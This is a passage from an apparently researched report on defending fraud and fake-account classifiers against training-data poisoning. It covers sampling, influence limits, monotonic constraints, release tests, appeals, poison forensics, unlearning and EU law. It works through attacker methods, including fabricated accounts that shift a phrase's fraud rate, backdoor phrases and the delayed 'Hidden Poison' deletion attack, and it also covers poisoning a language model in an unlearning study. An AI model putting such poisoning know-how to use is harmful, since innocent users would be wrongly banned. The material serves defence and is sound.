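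Responses from other people were a better sign of genuine use. For 80 per cent of the promoters' accounts, fewer than a fifth of posts received any comments, while about 70 per cent of normal users received comments on a larger share. If a platform trained its model only on accounts above this level, and fabricated accounts behaved like the promoters', four in five would be excluded and an attacker would need 85,000 accounts instead of the 17,000 in the dilution example. Attackers would probably have their accounts comment on one another's posts, so the platform would have to ignore comments from within the same cluster. The rule would also exclude about 30 per cent of normal users, and a model trained without them might misjudge people whose posts attract little attention.

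Identity checks are stricter but exclude more people. Wang and colleagues judged that Weibo users who had verified a phone number or national ID were very unlikely to be paid promoters, because they could be held legally responsible for their posts. Only about a tenth of the 723,000 accounts they collected were verified this way. A classifier whose legitimate examples all came from that tenth might treat everyone else as suspicious.

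Admission rules of this kind mainly defend against false-negative poisoning. In false-positive poisoning, the fabricated accounts are scam accounts that the operator catches early, and a rule that kept young scam accounts out of the training data would also exclude most real fraud. The operator could instead require evidence from someone unconnected with an account, such as a cardholder's dispute, before using the account as an example of fraud. This would make each fabricated account more expensive, but it would also delay the model's learning about new scams.

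An operator can also make poisoning harder by weighting old and recent data equally. Suppose the 200 genuine users of the rare phrase joined evenly over a year, and the operator gives the latest month five times the weight of any other. An attacker whose accounts all arrived in that month would need about 52 of them to reach a 50 per cent fraud rate, instead of the 196 needed with equal weights.

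Leaving out recent data altogether would make a classifier less accurate, as Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018) found in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*. They trained a malware classifier on files scanned up to March 2013. It detected 68 per cent of the malware in the next batch of files but only 47 per cent in a batch from June 2014. Its false positive rate rose from 0.9 to 3.8 per cent between the two batches. A classifier trained on data up to June 2014 detected 77 per cent of the malware in the later batch. Limiting the weight of each month's data is therefore safer than waiting a long time before training on it.

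Xu and colleagues argue that random sampling also protects Facebook, because the 30 million approximate labels in the first stage of training cover less than 2 per cent of accounts. An attacker would therefore need thousands of accounts to get some into that stage labelled benign, and tens of thousands to poison the second stage, which uses human labels. They expect rules and reviewers to notice an attack of that size. But their list of datasets includes 260 million benign accounts in the first stage, which is closer to a tenth of Facebook's users, so getting fabricated accounts into that stage may be easier than they suggest.

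Sampling removes genuine and fabricated accounts that use a phrase at the same rate, so the phrase's fraud rate stays roughly the same. It helps mainly by leaving the model too few examples to learn from. A 2 per cent sample of the 396 accounts with the rare phrase would contain about eight.

### Limiting influence by track record

An operator can also make new participants earn their influence. *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (Resnick and Sami, 2008) describes the influence limiter, an algorithm designed for sites that predict what a user will like from other people's ratings. Whenever someone's rating changes a prediction for a user, the algorithm records the change. Once that user has rated the item, the algorithm checks whether the change made the prediction more or less accurate.

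Each rater's influence on the next item depends on this record. The most harm a rater can do is the total good they have done so far plus a small allowance, $c/n$. The operator chooses $n$, the number of fake identities to guard against, and $c$, the total damage to tolerate. No rater's net damage can exceed the allowance, so $n$ fake identities can do at most $c$ between them. This holds however many raters are honest.

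With $c = 10$ and $n = 1{,}000$, each rater has an allowance of 0.01, so a thousand fake raters could do 10 units of damage and 50,000 could do 500. The limiter doesn't protect against an unlimited number of fake identities, and Resnick and Sami proved that no useful system can. In the worst case, any system that limits the damage from $n$ fake raters to $c$ has to discard information from each genuine rater in proportion to $\log(n/c)$. This grows slowly, so guarding against a million identities instead of a thousand would mean discarding only 2.5 times as much information in this example, but guarding against an unlimited number would mean ignoring every rater.

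The method would suit user reports fairly well, with reports replacing ratings and a reviewer's verdict replacing the user's own rating. A patient attacker could still build up credit before filing false reports, but the net damage would stay within the allowance. That limit may not protect individual victims, because an attacker could offset the harm of getting a few honest users blocked by correctly reporting a lot of spam.

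Resnick and Sami's method is much less suited to accounts used as training examples. A classifier usually learns from all its examples together, so the operator has no record of what each account contributed. The method's guarantee also covers only the immediate effect of a rating, while poisoning takes effect through models trained later. Resnick and Sami list delayed effects as a problem for future research.

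A more serious difficulty is that the limiter needs outcomes the attacker doesn't supply. Suppose the platform judges each account's contribution by how well it helps predict which new accounts are fraudulent. An early fabricated account that made the rare phrase look suspicious would earn credit whenever another fabricated account with the phrase turned out to be a scam, and the limiter would give the attacker more influence.

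*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* proposes a related protocol for people deciding whether to deal with one another. It limits the damage from each malicious user, and the loss to each user doesn't depend on the size of the community. Because the limit is per user, an attacker can still do more damage by adding accounts.

### Features that are expensive to fabricate

*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) identifies two ways to build a classifier that resists tampering with its inputs. One is to use only features that are hard for an attacker to change. The other is to use features that an attacker can only increase, with a model whose score never falls when those features increase.

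Facebook's Deep Entity Classification, built by Xu and colleagues, follows the first approach and relies on features of the friends, groups and devices linked to an account. Attackers can easily control how many friend requests an account sends, but not how many its friends send. The system usually follows links for two steps, samples up to 50 neighbours for each feature, and summarises their values with statistics such as averages and percentiles. It leaves out the account's own features. Kahn (2020), in *Meet the A.I. that helped Facebook remove billions of fake accounts*, reports that Facebook expected standard account features to be too easy to game or to produce too many false positives.

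Xu and colleagues tested the system on accounts that had already passed several security checks. With the threshold set so that 95 per cent of flagged accounts were abusive, the system caught half of the abusive accounts, and a version with only one stage of training caught 22 per cent. A model based on each account's own behaviour couldn't reach that precision at any threshold. Some of the system's advantage over the behavioural model may have come from its training data, because the behavioural model learned only from the smaller set of human labels.

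Over a month of normal operation, 3.8 per cent of accounts were abusive, compared with an estimated 5.2 per cent without the system. Facebook had seen attackers adapt to earlier detectors within hours but reported no such cases after launching this one. These are the company's own measurements, and they concern evasion. Xu and colleagues discuss poisoning but did not test it.

Facebook's system, which examines an account's network of friends and groups, used 0.7 per cent of the company's computing power, but removing abusive accounts saved more than that. A bank screening a new applicant has no such network to examine. Even at Facebook, the system has less information when an account is inactive or has few connections, which makes it weaker against false-negative poisoning with quiet accounts.

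This design doesn't use phrases in an account's own profile as features, so fabricated accounts can't poison them directly. But an attacker could still harm an innocent person through features based on neighbours, by getting many abusive accounts to befriend that person until their connections looked abusive. Xu and colleagues consider this difficult because unanswered friend requests don't count, one bad connection isn't enough, and victims can ask for a human review. The attack would be easier against people who accept requests from strangers, as many did in the SybilFence study.

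*SocialWatch*, by Huang, Xie and colleagues, also describes features of the social network as hard to mimic. These include how many connections an account has and how important it is in the network.

### Rules for text

Text is the easiest feature to fabricate, since adding a phrase to a profile takes almost no effort. As a precaution, the model can ignore any phrase that fewer than, say, 1,000 accounts use. This would exclude the rare phrase, but fabricated accounts also count towards the minimum. If an attacker added 800 of them, the phrase would reach 1,000 users and have a fraud rate of 80 per cent. The attacker would therefore need about four times as many accounts, but the attack would do more damage if it succeeded.

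A stricter rule would count only established accounts labelled as legitimate. If a phrase had 1,000 such users and ten fraudulent ones, an attacker would need about 990 fabricated accounts to raise its fraud rate to 50 per cent. Incer and colleagues used a similar rule for the digital signatures that identify a program's publisher. A signature counted in a program's favour only if the publisher had signed at least 100 harmless programs and no malicious ones, and the researchers then checked each publisher by hand. Applied to phrases, the rule would exclude wording used only by scammers, so the operator would need separate rules for known scam messages.

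An operator could also replace exact words with broader categories, such as "contains a greeting". If 50,000 accounts fell into the category, the attack would take 49,000 accounts instead of 196. Incer and colleagues did something similar with packers, tools that hide a program's contents. Because an attacker can easily switch packers, they replaced the separate packer features with one that recorded whether a program used any packer. With broader categories, however, the model can no longer tell a harmless greeting from one that scammers favour. Converting phrases into numbers with a language model may not provide the same protection, because a flexible classifier could still single out the numbers for one phrase.

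Malware research gives a rough idea of how much accuracy a classifier might lose if its vocabulary is limited. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, trained detectors on text strings from Android apps, such as permissions and web addresses. A vocabulary of 10,000 strings covered only 27 per cent of the strings in a typical app during the test period. One model's F1 score rose from 42.9 to 48.1 out of 100 when it could use every string. The 10,000 strings were the most useful ones in training, so a vocabulary chosen for safety might lower the score more.

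Leaving text out of the classifier is the surest way to protect people who use a targeted phrase. Facebook's system shows that this can work when a platform has plenty of other evidence, but a service that screens messages for scams could hardly do without their text. Text features may also become less useful once attackers know about them. Xu and colleagues give the example of spammers who learn that a classifier looks for posted links and put the address in a photo instead. Tests without an active attacker may therefore overstate how much text improves accuracy.

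### Monotonic constraints

If a monotonic constraint allows a model only to raise its score when feature $j$ increases, then

$$f(x) \le f(x')$$

whenever $x$ and $x'$ are identical except that $x'$ has a higher value of $j$. Microsoft explains the appeal for malware detection. Attackers often pad malicious files with harmless-looking features to lower the score. A monotonic model looks only for malicious features, so padding can't help, and the attacker has to remove something malicious instead.

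Incer and colleagues tested this on 1.1 million programs. They kept only features that an attacker would find hard to change in the direction that helps the attacker, so they dropped several categories. At a false positive rate of about 1 per cent, the monotonic classifier detected 62 per cent of malware, compared with 75 per cent for an ordinary classifier. They recovered most of the loss by flagging any program that either classifier labelled malicious. In one version, the pair detected 73 per cent of malware, including 56 per cent that padding could not hide.

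How much a monotonic constraint weakens detection varies with the data. The monotonic classifiers in *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) averaged 99 per cent accuracy with under 2 per cent false positives, but on a small dataset. Herzog and colleagues found larger losses on 225,000 Android apps. The constraint lowered the F1 score from 38.1 to 23.9 for boosted trees, and from 48.1 to 38.4 for the researchers' own design. But none of the attacks they tried, which added up to 100 fragments of harmless code to each malicious app, evaded a monotonic detector. The strongest attack evaded the other detectors 96 per cent of the time on average.

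They also simulated an attacker who altered every malicious app while the operator retrained each month on 400 apps that analysts had labelled correctly. The ordinary boosted trees' score fell to 9.1, while the monotonic version's stayed at 23.9.

For an account classifier, a constraint of this kind would stop one type of false-negative poisoning. If a phrase can never lower the score, an attacker can't train the model to count it as evidence of honesty. Dilution could still work, because adding thousands of harmless-looking accounts could reduce the weight of a real fraud signal to almost nothing without making it negative.

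The monotonicity constraint does not stop false-positive poisoning, which works by raising the phrase's weight. Herzog and colleagues say that monotonicity does not prevent data poisoning. Incer and colleagues left poisoned training data out of their study and assumed that attackers have less reason to get harmless programs flagged. A fully monotonic model could harm genuine users of a phrase more, because ordinary signs of good behaviour could not offset the added suspicion.

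An operator can let evidence of good behavior lower an account's score if that evidence is hard to fake. *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2021) suggests that a Twitter account's score could fall as its follower count rises, since an account with many followers is expensive to buy. If a phrase could likewise only lower the score, poisoning could not make it cause false positives, but an attacker could use the phrase as a backdoor. Preventing the phrase from either raising or lowering the score would be the same as removing it from the classifier.

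Chen and colleagues also propose a stability rule, which caps how far a change in one feature can move the score in either direction, whatever the other features are. During training, software searches for a pair of inputs that breaks the rule, adjusts the model to correct the violation, and repeats until it can prove that no such pair remains. Compared with an unrestricted model, a classifier for Twitter spam accounts that satisfied five rules, some of them not stability rules, had a true positive rate 5.4 per cent lower and a false positive rate 0.1 per cent higher. They designed the rules to counter evasion, but because the proof applies to the finished model, the cap would hold even if the training data were poisoned.

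Suppose the score is the natural logarithm of the odds of fraud, and the operator caps the effect of any one text feature at 1. A phrase planted in fabricated accounts could then raise an ordinary user's estimated risk from 1 per cent to at most 2.7 per cent, however many accounts the attacker added. Someone already at 7 per cent could still reach 17 per cent. If the platform turned the phrase into separate features for profiles, messages and usernames, poisoning all three could also take an ordinary user to about 17 per cent, so the operator would need a single cap on the combined effect of all features that contain the phrase. The cap would also apply to phrases that do indicate fraud, so the model would need other evidence to catch the people who use them.

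## Limiting what a poisoned model can do

Once fabricated accounts have changed a model, the harm to innocent people depends on what the operator does with its scores. The expected number of people harmed is

$$H = n \times f \times a \times (1 - r)$$

Here $n$ is the number of innocent people who share the targeted feature, $f$ is the chance that the model flags each of them, $a$ is the chance that a flag leads to a serious action such as a ban, and $r$ is the chance that the operator reverses the action.

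In the worked example, 198 of the 200 genuine users of the rare phrase and 49,500 of the 50,000 users of the common phrase are innocent. The table shows how many of these innocent users would lose their accounts if the poisoned model flagged them all.

| Response to a flag | Rare phrase | Common phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic ban, no appeals | 198 | 49,500 |
| Automatic ban, 18% reversed on appeal | 162 | 40,590 |
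| Identity check that 95% pass, ban for the rest | 10 | 2,475 |

The identity check doesn't change the model, but it cuts the harm to a twentieth. The reduction would be smaller if the victims belonged to a community where many people lack the accepted documents. If only 70 per cent of them passed the check, 59 users of the rare phrase would lose their accounts.

The factors can also affect one another. If the person who hears an appeal sees the same poisoned score, $r$ may fall as $f$ rises.

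### Testing a model before release

An operator's first chance to reduce $f$ is before the new model makes any decisions, by running it on a trusted test set, a collection of accounts with independently checked labels that outsiders cannot add to. Overall accuracy on this set is a poor way to detect a narrow attack, because wrongly flagging 198 people in a million lowers it by only 0.02 percentage points. In Košťál and Jureček's malware experiment, the overall score hardly changed even though the classifier missed most of the altered programs.

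Separate error rates for small groups are more informative, but each group needs enough examples. If a model flags none of $k$ legitimate accounts chosen at random from a group, the operator can be 95 per cent confident that the group's true false-positive rate is below about $3/k$. Showing that the rate is below 5 per cent therefore takes about 60 checked accounts per group, and a platform with thousands of phrases is unlikely to have that many for each.

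It takes less work to insert each phrase into copies of trusted accounts and see how the scores change. With 10,000 phrases and 1,000 accounts, this requires calculating 10 million scores but no new labels. The test can reveal phrases that lower scores as well as phrases that raise them, so it could also find a backdoor if the operator takes the list of phrases from the new training data. It would miss an attack that targets a combination, such as a phrase used in one city, unless the operator tested that combination too.

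Comparing the old and new models on the same accounts needs no labels either. Suppose they classify 10,000 of the platform's million accounts differently. Only 0.02 per cent of accounts use the rare phrase, so by chance about two of the 10,000 would have it. If 198 do, coincidence is implausible. A real wave of fraud could cause the same pattern, so somebody still has to examine a few of the accounts.

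A slow attack is harder to see in this comparison. If the attacker added 16 accounts a month, the phrase's fraud rate would rise to only about 8 per cent in the first month, which might not change any verdicts. Comparing each new model with one from a year earlier, as well as with last month's, would reveal the accumulated change.

The operator can then run a trial in which the new model scores live accounts while the old one still makes the decisions. If 100 people who use the rare phrase join during the trial, the new model might flag all of them. Because those flags don't block anyone, the operator would eventually find that only one was a fraudster.

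The drawback of the trial is that card disputes can take months to arrive, and the new model stops no new scams in the meantime. A compromise is to enforce immediately against accounts that both models flag and hold back only the new model's additional flags. The trial also works less well if the attack continues, because the attacker's latest scam accounts would make many of the flags look correct.

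### From a score to an action

Graded responses start with measures that are easy to undo. An operator might first limit an account's payments, then ask for identification, and ban the account only if further evidence supports it. This lowers $a$ for innocent people only if each step adds new evidence.

A hypothetical example in the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) shows how a graded system can lack this protection. An online tutoring platform combines student ratings, lesson completion and punctuality into a score for each tutor. If the score stays below four out of five for three weeks, the system suspends the tutor for a month, and if low ratings persist, it closes the account permanently. Fabricated student accounts that kept giving low ratings could get a tutor suspended and then permanently removed, because both penalties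 rely on the same kind of evidence.

An operator can instead require a second, independent signal before a ban, such as a payment dispute from an unconnected cardholder. If 2 per cent of the innocent users of the rare phrase had such a signal, four of them would lose their accounts instead of 198. A second classifier trained on the same accounts would not be independent, since it could learn the same false association. The requirement would delay bans on real scammers, so the operator might restrict their payments while it waited.

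Payment limits also reduce the harm from false-negative poisoning. In the dilution example, 900 fraudulent accounts share a signal that the attacker has made look harmless. If the model passed them all and each could steal $5,000 before another control stopped it, the loss would be $4.5 million. A $200 limit on each new account would reduce that to $180,000 regardless of what the model had learned, though honest new customers would face the same limit.

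Another safeguard is to cap how many accounts one version of a model may block before a person approves more. Suppose the platform normally blocks 5 per cent of its 990,000 legitimate accounts, or 49,500. Poisoning the common phrase would nearly double that number, and a cap 10 per cent above the normal level would stop the increase early. Poisoning the rare phrase would add only about 190 accounts, an increase of 0.4 per cent, which is too few to reach that cap. A separate cap for each phrase, such as 20 additional blocks before review, would catch it.

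Human review can stop many of the remaining errors, but it is less effective if reviewers defer to the score, a tendency known as automation bias. Suppose reviewers who can't see the score would clear 95 per cent of the innocent users who use the rare phrase. If they can see the score and simply accept it in half of all cases, they will clear only 47.5 per cent, and 104 innocent users will be blocked instead of 10.

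An operator can measure how much reviewers defer to the model by adding accounts known to be honest to the review queue with artificially high scores. If reviewers reject many of those accounts, their agreement with the model is weak evidence that it is right.

Review capacity is also limited. At $20 per account, reviewing the 198 innocent users of the rare phrase would cost about $4,000, while reviewing the 49,500 innocent users of the common one would cost $990,000. An operator that had promised to review every flag might then spend less time on each, so a large attack could weaken the review as well as the model.

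### What appeals reveal

Appeals restore individual accounts and provide evidence about the model. An unusual number of successful appeals from people with something in common suggests that the model has learned a false association.

The total number of appeals is likely to hide that pattern. If one in five wrongly flagged people appealed, the platform would normally receive about 9,900 appeals from honest users, two of them from users of the rare phrase. After the attack, about 40 users of the phrase would appeal, twenty times as many as before, but total appeals would rise by only 0.4 per cent. The operator therefore has to count successful appeals by feature, as it does when comparing the verdicts of two models.

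Reversal rates can change when a platform changes how it moderates. YouTube relied more heavily on automatic removal early in the Covid-19 pandemic. Its published figures show that from April to June 2020 it reinstated about half of the videos whose removal users appealed, up from about a quarter in the previous three months. This case involved videos rather than accounts, and there was no attacker. The overall rate moved because the change affected the whole service. A narrow attack would affect only part of the service, so it might not move the overall rate.

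Most victims may never appeal. If 20 per cent appeal and 90 per cent of those appeals succeed, the operator reverses only 18 per cent of the bans, and 162 users of the rare phrase remain blocked. An operator that traces several successful appeals to one cause should therefore recheck everyone the model blocked for the same reason.

Fraudsters can appeal too, and if the operator accepted weak evidence, they could use appeals to change fraud labels to legitimate ones, which would help with false-negative poisoning. The operator also can't detect that kind of attack through appeals, because fraudsters have no reason to appeal an approval. It has to rely on reports from fraud victims or checks on approved accounts.

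### Rolling back and finding the cause

The quickest repair is to roll back to an earlier version of the model. This requires the operator to have kept old versions and a record of which accounts trained each one. This is a temporary fix, because an older model misses new kinds of fraud, and the next retraining will bring the problem back if the fabricated accounts are still in the data. After a slow attack lasting a year, the operator may have no recent version that predates the poisoning.

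To clean the data, the operator has to find the examples that caused the model's mistakes. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) introduces a method for neural networks that starts from one observed mistake. It groups the training examples by their effect on the model's parameters, then approximately removes one group's influence and checks the mistake again. If the model still gives the wrong answer with confidence, the method rules out that group. It then divides the remaining examples into new groups and repeats these steps until only the responsible ones are left.

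In one test on images, the researchers measured the model's loss on the wrong answer, which rises as the model becomes less likely to give that answer. The loss started at 0.09, fell to 0.02 when they removed an innocent group of examples, and rose to 6.91 when they removed a poisoned group. Across the main tests, at least 98.4 per cent of the examples the method identified as poisoned were poisoned, and it found at least 96.8 per cent of all the poisoned examples.

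Most of those tests used images. The closest to account data was a backdoor in a malware classifier, planted without changing any labels. The method found 98.2 per cent of the poisoned files, while two existing defences adapted for comparison found 15.1 per cent and none. Shan and colleagues also tested attackers who tried to evade the method by making poisoned examples resemble ordinary ones. This slightly reduced the method's accuracy but weakened the attack much more. In a face-recognition test, the attack's success rate fell from 99.5 to 28.3 per cent, and the method still found 96.7 per cent of the poisoned images.

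Tracing starts from a known mistake, which a successful appeal could provide for an account classifier. An operator that already suspects a particular phrase can list the fraudulent accounts that use it, so tracing is more useful when nobody knows which feature caused the mistake.

Neither approach can show that someone planted the examples, because both would lead just as easily to real scammers who had started using the phrase. The method's precision also matters, because an error could lead the operator to accuse an innocent user.

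*Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes a related method that traces poisoning to contributors instead of individual examples. It was designed for federated learning, in which participants jointly train a model without pooling their data. It might suit banks that share a fraud model and suspect that poisoned data entered through one of them.

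### Retraining and unlearning

Once the operator has deleted all the fabricated accounts, retraining from scratch removes their influence completely. But Schoepf and Foster (2024) point out in *Potion* that retraining fails if unidentified poison remains in the data. As with clustering, finding only half of the fabricated accounts would barely help. Finding 96.8 per cent of them, as in the weakest of Shan and colleagues' main results, would lower the rare phrase's fraud rate from 50 to about 4 per cent.

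Machine unlearning is meant to remove the influence of chosen examples from a trained model with less computation than retraining. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight methods on an image classifier and a language model that judged film reviews. None of the methods consistently matched retraining, even with the full list of poisoned examples and up to a tenth of the computation used in the original training.

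The results depended on the type of attack. One attack meant to lower the image classifier's overall accuracy reduced it to 69.6 per cent. Continuing to train on the clean data raised it to 86.7 per cent, close to the 89.2 per cent that retraining achieved. The same method usually failed to remove targeted poisoning, which is more like an attack on a phrase, even when overall accuracy stayed high. An operator who checked only accuracy could therefore wrongly conclude that unlearning had worked.

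Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations for why poisoning is hard to undo, supported by experiments on simpler models. Poisoned examples shift a model's parameters further than the same number of ordinary examples, so undoing the change takes more training. They also shift the parameters in directions that training on clean examples does little to correct.

Other evidence is similarly mixed. *MUBox* (2025) found that the success of unlearning methods varied significantly with the type and setting of the attack. Schoepf and Foster studied the harder case in which the operator has found only some of the poison. Unlearning with their method reduced accuracy by an average of 1.41 per cent, compared with 5.68 per cent for an earlier method.

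All of these experiments used neural networks, which can take a lot of compute to retrain. The boosted trees that banks commonly use are usually quick to train, so a bank has little reason to accept an approximate repair. A platform with a large neural network might use unlearning as a stopgap, but it should run its release tests on the repaired model before relying on it.

Deleting data can also activate an attack. *Hidden Poison*, by Di, Douglas and colleagues, describes an attacker who adds poisoned examples that have little effect at first, then asks the operator to delete some of them. An attacker using fabricated accounts could add the 196 scam accounts along with about 3,560 quiet ones that also used the rare phrase, so that the phrase's fraud rate was only 5 per cent. If the attacker later had the quiet accounts deleted under a privacy law, the rate would return to 50 per cent at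 the next retraining. Operators therefore need to test a model after large deletions as well as after adding new data.

### Legal duties in the European Union

EU law gives people some protection when an operator acts on a model's output. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that relies solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Closing someone's bank account would probably have such an effect. Exceptions apply when a contract makes the decision necessary, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented to it. An operator relying on a contract or consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

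A system with a human reviewer can still fall under Article 22 of the GDPR. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. By the same reasoning, a reviewer who merely follows a fraud score may give an operator little legal protection.

Article 17 of the Digital Services Act also requires social networks and other online platforms to give specific reasons when they suspend or close an account over illegal content or a breach of their terms, and to disclose any use of automated means. This duty does not cover deceptive high-volume commercial content. If a poisoned model misclassified a user as a spammer, the platform might wrongly apply this exception and give the user no explanation.

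Article 20, as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, gives users at least six months to complain from the day the platform informs them of its decision. Platforms must handle complaints in a timely, diligent and non-arbitrary way, and cannot decide them solely by automated means. Verfassungsblog (2024), a legal analysis site, notes that the article requires decisions "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff", which seems to allow staff to supervise the process without examining every complaint.

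*Article 15* of the EU's AI Act explicitly mentions poisoning. It requires high-risk systems to include, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate their training data. Developers of systems that keep learning must also reduce the risk of biased outputs influencing later inputs. This requirement would cover a classifier retrained on its own wrongful blocks as examples of fraud.

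Article 15 does not apply to most of the classifiers discussed here, because it covers only high-risk systems. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes systems that assess creditworthiness, except those that detect financial fraud. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reports that the Commission's draft guidelines limit this exception to systems whose main intended purpose is fraud detection. The exception does not cover checks for money laundering, though these are often outside the category anyway because they do not usually assess creditworthiness. Article 15 would therefore not normally apply to a bank's dedicated fraud classifier, but it probably would apply to a credit-scoring model that also looked for fraud.

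Some fraud and account classifiers count as high-risk. The European Commission gives the example of a system that flags applications for public benefits as possible fraud. It is high-risk even though a case handler makes the decision, because a flag can delay or suspend a payment. The system that closes tutors' accounts is also high-risk, because closing an account ends the tutor's work on the platform.

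These duties are not yet in force. Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (June 2026) gave the expected dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amending law containing those dates took effect on 27 July.
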